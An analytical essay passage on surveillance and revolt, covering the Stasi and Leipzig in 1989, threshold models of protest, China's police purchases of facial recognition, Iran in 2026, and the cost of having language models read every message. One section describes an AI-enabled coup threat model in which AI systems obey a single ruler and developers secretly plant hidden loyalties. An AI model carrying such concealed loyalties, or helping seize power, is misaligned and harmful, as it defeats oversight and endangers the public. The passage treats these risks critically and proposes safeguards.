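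Münkel (2024), in *Herbst ’89 im Blick der Stasi*, an edited selection of those reports, concludes that the Stasi was very well informed at every stage of the crisis and told the leadership what it knew. In September it reported that party members hardly differed any more from non-members. Of its 239 reports on domestic affairs in 1989, 50 went to the country's leader, Erich Honecker. His handwritten marks show that he saw them, but Münkel says nobody can tell whether he took them seriously. The minutes of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, refer directly to only one report, about opponents' plans for the local elections in May, though the Politburo discussed many of the events that the reports covered.

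Honecker had plenty of information about discontent, though much of it came with a misleading explanation. The common view that the regime collapsed because dictators hear only what they want to hear is therefore only partly true of East Germany. Neither Honecker nor the Stasi could know how many people would join a protest once others had started one.

### Hidden preferences and protest thresholds

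The economist Timur Kuran offered a reason why such things are hard to know a few months before the Berlin Wall fell. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, gives the name preference falsification to the habit of hiding one's real political views. In his model, a person gains approval and avoids punishment by siding with the stronger camp, but pretending has a psychological cost. She supports the opposition if

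F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

where S is the share of people she expects to support the opposition. F and f are the social rewards of siding with the opposition and the government, and each grows with the size of that camp. Her private view, x, runs from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely against it), and N is the satisfaction of being honest about it. As S rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, until at some point she changes sides. That point is her threshold, and the more she dislikes the government, the lower it is.

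Suppose a town has ten people, and each person's threshold is the number of others who must already be protesting before he or she will join.

| | Thresholds of the ten people | Number who protest |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 |
| A week later | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 9 |

On the first Monday one person protests alone, because nobody else is willing to join a single protester. During the week one woman's brother escapes to the West, and her threshold falls from 2 to 1. She joins, the two protesters bring out the person whose threshold is 2, and this continues until only one person is still at home. The average threshold has fallen only from 4.7 to 4.6, so a police report on the town's mood would have been almost the same in both weeks.

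The police could still have prevented this by arresting the one person who would protest alone. A secret police that finds such people early can keep a discontented country quiet for a long time. East Germany had no mass demonstrations between 1953 and 1989. North Korea's government also watches its people closely, and it has not fallen.

Kuran shows that even people with every reason to pay attention have failed to see revolutions coming. Sixteen months before the shah of Iran fled, a CIA study described his position as very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who replaced him, privately told aides in the spring of 1978 that the shah would stay in power. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe, where people had misled one another, and themselves, about the chances of an uprising by hiding their dislike of communism.

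The theory is better at explaining why the revolution came as a surprise than why it happened. Nobody can observe thresholds beforehand, so after any upheaval a researcher can say they must have been low. Kuran accepts part of this criticism and predicts that revolutions will keep surprising people.

### Thirteen Mondays in Leipzig

In the summer of 1989 thousands of East Germans left for the West through Hungary and Czechoslovakia. In Leipzig, people had gathered every Monday for years to pray for peace at St Nicholas' Church. On 4 September about 1,200 people assembled there with banners, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* The political scientist Susanne Lohmann counts demonstrations on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September. Her *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997) records more than 300,000 people on 6 November, 120 times the number of opponents the Stasi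 had counted in June. The Wall opened three days later, and East Germany ceased to exist within a year.

Kuran explains the protests through social pressure, whereas Lohmann argues that protesters responded to information. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann studied 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991 and interprets each crowd as publicly revealing something about the regime that people had kept to themselves. On this reasoning, the public learns little from a march by known dissidents, whose views it already knew, but learns something new from a large crowd of ordinary workers.

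Lohmann's 1997 essay includes a model that shows how little a secret police could learn even from perfect files. Ten people can overthrow a government if at least three of them revolt. Success is worth 1 to everyone, and each person has a private cost of protesting somewhere between 0 and 1. She protests if her cost is lower than the chance that her participation decides the outcome, which happens when exactly two of the other nine protest. Three different expectations then turn out to be correct:

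- If everyone expects nobody to protest, nobody does.
- If everyone expects each of the others to protest with a probability of 3.6 percent, they do, and a revolt succeeds about once in 200 attempts.
- If everyone expects a probability of 28 percent, that also comes true, and a revolt succeeds 57 percent of the time.

The people have the same grievances and fears in every case. The cases differ only in what people believe about one another, and those beliefs can change in an evening.

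The Stasi may also have been watching the wrong people. In *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, Opp, Voss and Gern (1995) found that no group had organised the decisive demonstration of 9 October and, based on their surveys, regarded the organised opposition as marginal. Dale, in *East Germany 1989*, had the impression that activists were much more likely than others to march, but saw no reason to doubt Opp, Voss and Gern's research. Their main survey, of 1,300 Leipzig residents, took place a year after the events, and Lohmann warns that people who know a revolution succeeded may misremember what they thought beforehand.

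### The decision not to shoot

On 8 October Mielke ordered all his staff to full readiness and told regional offices to prepare for "offensive measures" against gatherings, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. Many people in Leipzig expected a massacre like the one in Beijing four months earlier. The next evening about 70,000 people marched through the city, past thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and nobody opened fire.

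Accounts differ over who deserves the credit, which Egon Krenz, who was responsible for security in the party leadership, later claimed. The commanders in Leipzig seem to have had no clear order from Berlin until the march was nearly over, and they could not have dispersed a crowd of that size without killing many people. Three local party officials had joined the conductor Kurt Masur that day in a public appeal for calm.

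By then, surveillance could help the government only if someone was willing to shoot. The armed men lived in the same society as the marchers, and the Stasi had been reporting for weeks that the regime's own supporters were losing faith. When crowds occupied the Stasi's offices in Erfurt on 4 December and stormed its Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990, its armed officers did not fire either. In Romania in December 1989, the security forces did shoot at first. Then the army refused to continue, and within days soldiers had arrested and executed the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu.

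Moscow's role was at least as important. Soviet troops had saved the East German government in 1953, but in 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, kept them in their barracks. If he had sent them out, Leipzig might be an example of successful repression. The government still depended on people who could refuse to help it, including Gorbachev.

### Most dictators fall to insiders

On 17 October Honecker's colleagues in the Politburo voted to remove him from office, and Mielke voted with the rest. Four days earlier the Stasi had sent much of the Politburo its reports on the public mood, which normally stayed inside the ministry. Münkel thinks the power struggle is the most likely reason they were sent. Information that the Stasi had gathered to protect the leadership may therefore have helped Honecker's colleagues remove him.

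Dictators who fall are usually removed by insiders. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* examines 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by irregular means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders from the government, the security forces or the leader's own circle removed 205 of them, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

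Revolts have removed a growing share of autocrats. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street* describes an update of Svolik's data to 2012, in which the share rose from 4 percent during the Cold War to 12 percent after it. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, link the accompanying fall in coups partly to the decline of military regimes, from 38 percent of autocracies before 1990 to under 10 percent.

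These categories understate the influence of crowds, since insiders often act because people are in the streets, as Honecker's colleagues did. Uprisings may also be rare because dictators work hard to prevent them. Even so, a ruler who watches only the public is guarding against the causes of about a fifth of the exits in Svolik's data. Generals, ministers and police chiefs are more likely to remove him. Software could read their messages too, but the ruler would then have most reason to fear whoever ran it.

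Svolik argues that only the threat of removal stops a dictator from taking more power at his allies' expense. A few dictators, such as Stalin, gain so much power that the threat no longer works, and they tend to leave office for other reasons, such as death or invasion. AI might put many more rulers in that position.

### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society. If AI systems and robots took over those jobs, they could all obey one person. There would be no commanders to hesitate, as those in Leipzig did, and strikes would lose their force. The ruler could even replace the allies who had helped him into office, the kind of people who have removed most dictators. Forethought thinks such a coup could happen in an established democracy, and that heads of state, military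 officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt one.

This could happen without anyone intending to build an army for a tyrant. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government rushes to buy military robots during a confrontation with a rival. Its engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. Forethought also worries that developers could secretly make AI systems loyal to the developers themselves, and that a few people could keep the most capable systems for their own use.

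*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that expensive armoured horsemen favoured aristocracies, while guns helped democracies by giving power to whoever could raise large and willing armies. Cheap smart weapons could end that advantage, because a government's military strength would no longer depend on its popularity. The essay also notes that rulers have long recruited police from a different ethnic group than the local population so that they would be readier to use violence. Bahrain similarly used foreign forces in 2011. With robots, any government would have enforcers with no ties to the crowd.

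A reader disputes this history in a comment on the essay, pointing out that pikemen, archers and guns had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, yet democracy did not follow for centuries. But the argument about refusal does not depend on this history. In both Kuran's and Lohmann's models, people join a revolt because they expect it to succeed, and they have less reason to expect that if the guards never waver. Voters who receive generous payments from an automated economy would face the same difficulty if a later government cancelled elections, because they could neither strike nor win over the army.

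### What could still restrain such a ruler

For now, an automated army would depend on chip factories, power stations, repair crews and engineers, many of them in other countries. The people who do this work could have the power over a ruler that Iran's oil workers had over the shah. But a small group is easier to pay well and to watch, and the ruler would depend on them less as machines learned to do the repairs. In the meantime, a ruler may not need to automate everything. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

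Rivalry among the people who control the systems could last longer. A president, a general and the head of an AI company might each be able to change which orders the machines follow, and none could be sure that another had not already done so. Secret loyalties would therefore threaten the ruler as well as the public. The conflict Svolik describes between a dictator and his allies would continue among fewer people, and it could lead to a balance of power or a very fast coup.

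In the discussion below *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a critic also argues that no number of robots can secure mines and factories against a truly hostile population unless the ruler is willing to kill or expel most of it, so rulers would still need some popular consent. This reply relies on the ruler's reluctance to kill, but historically much of that reluctance came from the people who had to do the killing.

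Forethought proposes building safeguards before the technology arrives. AI companies would train systems to refuse to help with a coup, and independent auditors would check them for hidden loyalties. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person command enough of it to seize power. This resembles the coup-proofing that Houle studied, and it could likewise weaken defence against other enemies. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but argues that one side alone cannot cancel all of them and that a leader who never sees an opportunity may never try.

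A machine that always obeyed the law might be safer than a soldier, who can give in to threats or bribes, but its value would depend on who writes the law. East German law made it a crime to stay in an unauthorised crowd after the police ordered people to leave, so robots that strictly enforced the law could have broken up the Leipzig march.

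## China: does facial recognition prevent unrest?

Chinese police use cameras and software for much of the surveillance that the Stasi did with informers. China is also far more unequal than East Germany was, with an income Gini of about 47 according to its statistics bureau. That makes it closer to the society people fear AI will create, with great private fortunes and a government determined to prevent revolt. Because Chinese police buy their technology through public contracts, economists can test whether it reduces unrest.

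### Police buy more after unrest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) provide the main evidence in *AI-tocracy*. They used GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports around the world, to identify 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. These include protests, public demands for aid or policy changes, and threats, such as to boycott. The researchers also searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 firms that make facial-recognition software, and found about 28,000 contracts with police and other security bodies. In one, a city police force in Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people, roughly the population of the whole province.

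Police bought more of this software in the quarter after unrest in their prefecture. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, and the increase faded within a few quarters, which suggests police were reacting to events. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. Forces that had bought the software later hired fewer officers and gave a larger share of new recruits desk jobs.

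The average prefecture had 2.4 incidents a quarter, with a standard deviation of 18.5. A change of one standard deviation is therefore very large, and a few prefectures with frequent unrest strongly influence these results.

Something else, such as rapid growth, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which can affect whether a crowd gathers but should not otherwise affect what police buy. They used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted unrest. Weather alone predicted little. It mattered mainly on days with unrest elsewhere in China, when a thunderstorm could affect whether a particular city joined in. The estimated effect of unrest on purchases was 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. But the procedure splits the data at random, and the median estimate across a hundred different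 splits was 0.24. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction is the same as in the simpler comparison.

### Did the software reduce unrest?

This is harder to test, because police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make it look as if the software caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that favours unrest had less effect in prefectures whose police already owned more of the software. Their basic estimate is

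unrest = 0.918 × W − 0.008 × A − 0.227 × W × A

where W is how much the weather favours unrest and A is the amount of facial recognition that the police had bought by the previous quarter. All three quantities are in standard deviations from their averages, and the full equation also allows for lasting differences between prefectures and for changes that affected the whole country.

Weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations where police owned an average amount of facial recognition technology. The rise was 0.69, about a quarter smaller, where they owned one standard deviation more. The margin of error for this reduction runs from almost zero to about a half, and two of the four versions of the estimate miss the usual standard of statistical significance. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both the software and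 the cameras. Cameras alone had no clear effect.

The one-quarter reduction applies only to surges in unrest caused by the weather, not to Chinese unrest overall. In average weather (W = 0), an extra standard deviation of police software lowers unrest by only 0.008 standard deviations, or about 0.15 incidents per quarter. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because police chose which places got the software. MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* quotes the researchers as saying they "cannot directly estimate the effect" on unrest, though Beraja told the outlet that the technology seems effective in "chilling unrest".

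Well-run or prosperous cities might buy more of all technology and also be calmer. To check whether this explained the result, Beraja and colleagues repeated the test with facial recognition bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals, schools and state banks. Its effect was about a fifth as large as that of the security services' purchases and was not distinguishable from zero. A history of unrest did not change the effect of the weather on unrest, and accounting for police hiring made little difference to the main result.

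These checks rule out the most obvious alternative explanations. But a police force that buys facial recognition after a riot may also recruit informers, detain organisers and have more posts deleted. The effects of this wider crackdown could then be mistaken for effects of the software.

Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think China's stability rests primarily on AI. They measure local incidents, most of which pose no danger to the Communist Party. A government can have fewer street protests and still be in more danger if the people who stay home are hiding their views, as many East Germans did.

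### What the companies gained

Police contracts also helped the firms that won them. After winning a first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6 percent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. These firms were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract in a place with similar unrest came from another public body. That is a large difference, because only about 1 percent of firms with such police contracts exported.

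One likely reason is that a contract can give a firm access to police video and identity records, and software trained on this data can also recognise customers in a shop. Product releases are a rough measure of innovation, and Beraja and colleagues accept that most of the releases were small advances. They found no sign that other facial-recognition firms lost out.

They call the result an "AI-tocracy", in which unrest leads the government to buy AI, and the purchases improve the AI that helps it keep control. This weakens the hope, drawn from Ansell and Samuels's theory, that AI entrepreneurs could push autocracies toward democracy, because entrepreneurs whose best customer is the police have less reason to challenge the state.

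### Paying people or watching them

Rulers share wealth partly because they fear revolt, so a ruler who can prevent revolt more cheaply may share less. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) explains why. People hide their views, so a dictator does not know which citizens are committed opponents, and he spends on schools, hospitals and welfare for everyone. This does not win over the committed opponents, but it keeps home the moderates they would need for a large protest. If surveillance identifies the committed opponents, he can detain them and spend less on everyone else.

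Suppose a town of 100,000 people has 100 would-be organisers. Welfare generous enough to keep the moderates quiet costs $50 per resident, or $5 million, and detaining one person costs $20,000. If the police know exactly who the organisers are, detaining them all costs $2 million. If only one in ten of the people they detain is an organiser, they must detain 1,000 people to catch them all, which costs $20 million. Detention is cheaper than welfare only if more than 40 percent of those detained are organisers.

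Xu tested the idea on the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system that reached Chinese counties at different times. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone blacklisted for taking complaints to higher authorities bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. The second phase put street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Like Bai and Jia in their study of the imperial examinations, Xu compared how counties changed before and after the project reached them.

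Counties in prefectures that had completed the first phase by 2005 spent 3.6 to 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have. Counties with the new cameras detained about 0.1 more political prisoners per county each year. That nearly doubled the average of 0.13, but it adds just over 60 known detentions a year across all the pilot counties.

Social spending still grew in the watched counties, but more slowly. Xu found that the shortfall in welfare, education and farm spending was about 60 percent larger than the increase in security spending, so higher police spending would not fully explain it.

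The evidence that the cameras increased repression is stronger than the evidence that they made the government less generous. After the cameras arrived, pilot counties had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds than expected, but the numbers of welfare centres and school pupils did not change. Most of the other declines were in harvests of grain, cotton and oil crops. Xu uses these as a sign of government support for farming, but many other things affect a harvest. The gap in political prisoners had closed by 2017, either because the police had already detained most of the dissidents or because the rest had learned to hide.

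Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that do not rely on oil or similar income, because they have to consider the cost of welfare. A government that grew rich from AI could afford both welfare and surveillance, as the Gulf monarchies can, but Xu's findings suggest that it would have less need to pay for welfare.

### False alarms and missed threats

In the example of the town, the outcome depends on how many of the people detained are really organisers. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that software will never be good at finding them. A system that looks for future opponents gives each person a risk score, and somebody must set the threshold at which the police act. Lowering the threshold catches more real opponents, but also more innocent people, who then have a grievance.

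The trade-off is severe because real opponents are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a system that is 99 percent accurate in a population where one person in 10,000 is a threat. A city of 10 million would have 1,000 threats. The system would catch 990 of them but also flag 1 percent of the other 9,999,000 people, which is 99,990. Only about one in a hundred of the people it flags would be a threat.

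The table compares this setting with two others. With the strict threshold, the system flags one innocent person in 10,000, but I assume it catches only 60 percent of the threats. In the last row, the police run everyone flagged by the first setting through a second, separate check that is also 99 percent accurate.

| Setting | Threats caught | Threats missed | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are threats |
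|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 990 | 10 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Strict threshold | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 38% |
| Low threshold, then a second check | 980 | 20 | 1,000 | 49% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate the case when they write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. As the last row shows, adding a good second source of information raises the share of real threats among the people flagged from 1 percent to about half, enough to make repression cheaper than welfare in the example town. In practice the second source would help less, because the two would make some of the same mistakes. For example, someone flagged because his cousin is an activist would probably look suspicious to both.

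False alarms also matter less to a government that is willing to question some innocent people. If police only visit or question the people they flag, 1,000 mistakes in a city of 10 million may cause little trouble, but 100,000 arrests would cause a great deal.

Two of their other arguments are stronger. People adapt to surveillance by using coded language, wearing masks or leaving their phones at home, which makes software trained on their past behaviour less reliable. Officials also distort the data. In 2022, when depositors in Henan province tried to travel to a protest over frozen bank accounts, local officials reportedly turned their Covid health codes red to stop them. This was a deliberate abuse rather than a failure of automated control, as Anastasopoulos and Lian treat it. It worked for a time, but people learned from it that the codes were not only about health.

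Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can identify a known person or sort leads for human investigators, so their argument is compatible with most of what Beraja and colleagues found. Facial recognition can discourage protest without predicting anything if people expect the police to identify them afterwards.

### Protests in a watched country

This kind of deterrence works less well when many people protest at once. In October 2022 Peng Lifa, acting alone, criticised President Xi Jinping and China's strict Covid controls on banners he hung from a Beijing bridge. CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks civic freedoms, reports that he received a nine-year sentence. In November 2022 crowds in several cities protested against lockdowns, and many people held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for.

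On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the Covid rules since the pandemic began. The protests were one reason for the change, and the economic strain of the lockdowns was another. Police later detained some of the protesters. Surveillance had not prevented the protests, but it could still help police punish people afterwards.

Protests have continued since. The *China Dissent Monitor* (2026), published by the American pro-democracy organisation Freedom House, collects reports of dissent from news, civil society groups and Chinese social media. It counted 3,704 events in 2024 and 5,343 in 2025, a rise of 44 percent. Workers led more than half of the protests in the last quarter of 2025. Most protests in China are about local, practical matters such as unpaid wages, unfinished flats or property managers' fees.

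Freedom House's count then fell to 846 events between April and June 2026, 45 percent fewer than a year earlier. In February the government had told social media platforms to remove or hide posts that stir up "negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then dropped by half, which could explain nearly all of the fall in the count.

This is a reason for caution about *AI-tocracy*, which relies on news reports. Beraja and colleagues argue that censors had generally left local unrest alone, and that Radio Free Asia's counts were similar to their own. They also got similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. These are reasonable defences for 2014 to 2020. But GDELT gave about 1,300 incidents a year for all of China, including demands and threats, while Freedom House counted four times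 as many events in 2025. Some of the difference may reflect a real increase in protest, but the news probably missed many events. If police bought facial recognition in the same places and months in which censors became stricter, the software would look more effective than it was.

The rise in protests to 2025 shows that people with a pressing grievance still protest under heavy surveillance. It does not show that surveillance failed, because there might have been even more protests without it. Repression can also draw more people into a protest. In June 2026 dozens of people in Chongqing protested about a man who had tortured and killed cats and dogs. Police detained some of them on the first day of a larger demonstration, and more residents then joined in. The demonstration lasted four days before police cleared it.

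### Iran in 2026

Iran went further than China in using cameras against a particular form of dissent. After the protests that began in 2022 over the death in custody of Mahsa Amini, a young woman arrested over the dress code, the government installed AI-equipped street cameras to detect women who broke the code, but many women kept breaking it. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people in all 31 provinces joined protests in January 2026, the largest since the 1979 revolution.

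The cameras neither prevented nor ended the uprising in Iran. The government used live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and Anastasopoulos and Lian say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Armed men in East Germany did not shoot, but in Iran enough of them did to put down the uprising, including some foreigners with no ties to the crowd.

Surveillance may matter more after the shooting stops. In October, Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) described the search as the start of a new era of repression. Facial recognition is well suited to finding people who appear in old footage, though police can also find them through informers, phone records and confessions. Some Iranians remain defiant. On 16 September, the fourth anniversary of Amini's death, shopkeepers in several western cities closed their shops despite a heavy security presence, according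 to videos and messages cited in Iran International's *Security forces deploy as shops in western Iran strike* (2026).

### When software can read every message

*AI-tocracy* studies facial recognition, and its data end in 2020, before large language models could read and summarise text as well as they do now. The Golden Shield's early internet tools searched for keywords, which people can avoid by using other words. A language model can often work out what a coded phrase means from the rest of the conversation.

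It also makes reading messages cheap. Suppose the 10 million people of a city each send 50 messages a day. If a person needed five seconds to read each message, one day's messages would take about 694,000 hours, or some 87,000 readers working eight-hour shifts. That is close to the Stasi's entire full-time staff. If each message is 30 tokens long and a model costs 10 cents per million tokens, reading them all costs about $1,500 a day.

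An AI model could make the second check in the table affordable by reading a flagged person's messages from the past year before any officer got involved.

Surveillance with language models would not solve the problem that defeated the Stasi, which knew about the discontent but not how many people would act on it. People who know that a machine reads everything will write less of what they think, and strongly encrypted messages may stay out of reach. In *State surveillance and collective dissent*, Nandong uses a theoretical model to show that surveillance can create a climate of fear, but can also encourage dissent by helping people coordinate when they have access to public information. Nobody can yet say which effect would be stronger with language models.

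### Surveillance in democracies

Democracies can buy the same cameras and software, but they differ in what the law lets them do with the results and in whether a government that abuses them can lose office. Xu contrasts the growth of surveillance in dictatorships with its retreat in the West after 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed secret American programmes. The US Congress limited the collection of phone records in 2015, and the European Union's strict privacy law took effect in 2018. Xu adds that American surveillance had focused mainly on international communications, whereas dictatorships mostly watch their own citizens.

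Courts can also set limits. In 2019 the Moscow metro's cameras identified Nikolay Glukhin, a solo protester. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that using facial recognition on him without strict safeguards had violated his right to privacy. Russia no longer recognises the court, but the ruling is a precedent for the democracies that do.

Democratic governments also have less need to spy on people to learn their opinions, because elections, newspapers and lawful protests reveal them, so the results from China may not apply to democracies. A police force in a democracy might well buy more cameras after a riot, but the people it identified with them could go to court, complain to the press and vote.

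These protections depend on the courts, legislatures and elections that leaders weaken during democratic erosion. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office and distributed their names to officials in an easy-to-use computer program called Maisanta. Hsieh and colleagues, cited by Xu, found that these voters' earnings then fell by 5 percent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. Venezuela still held competitive elections at the time, and the program needed no AI.
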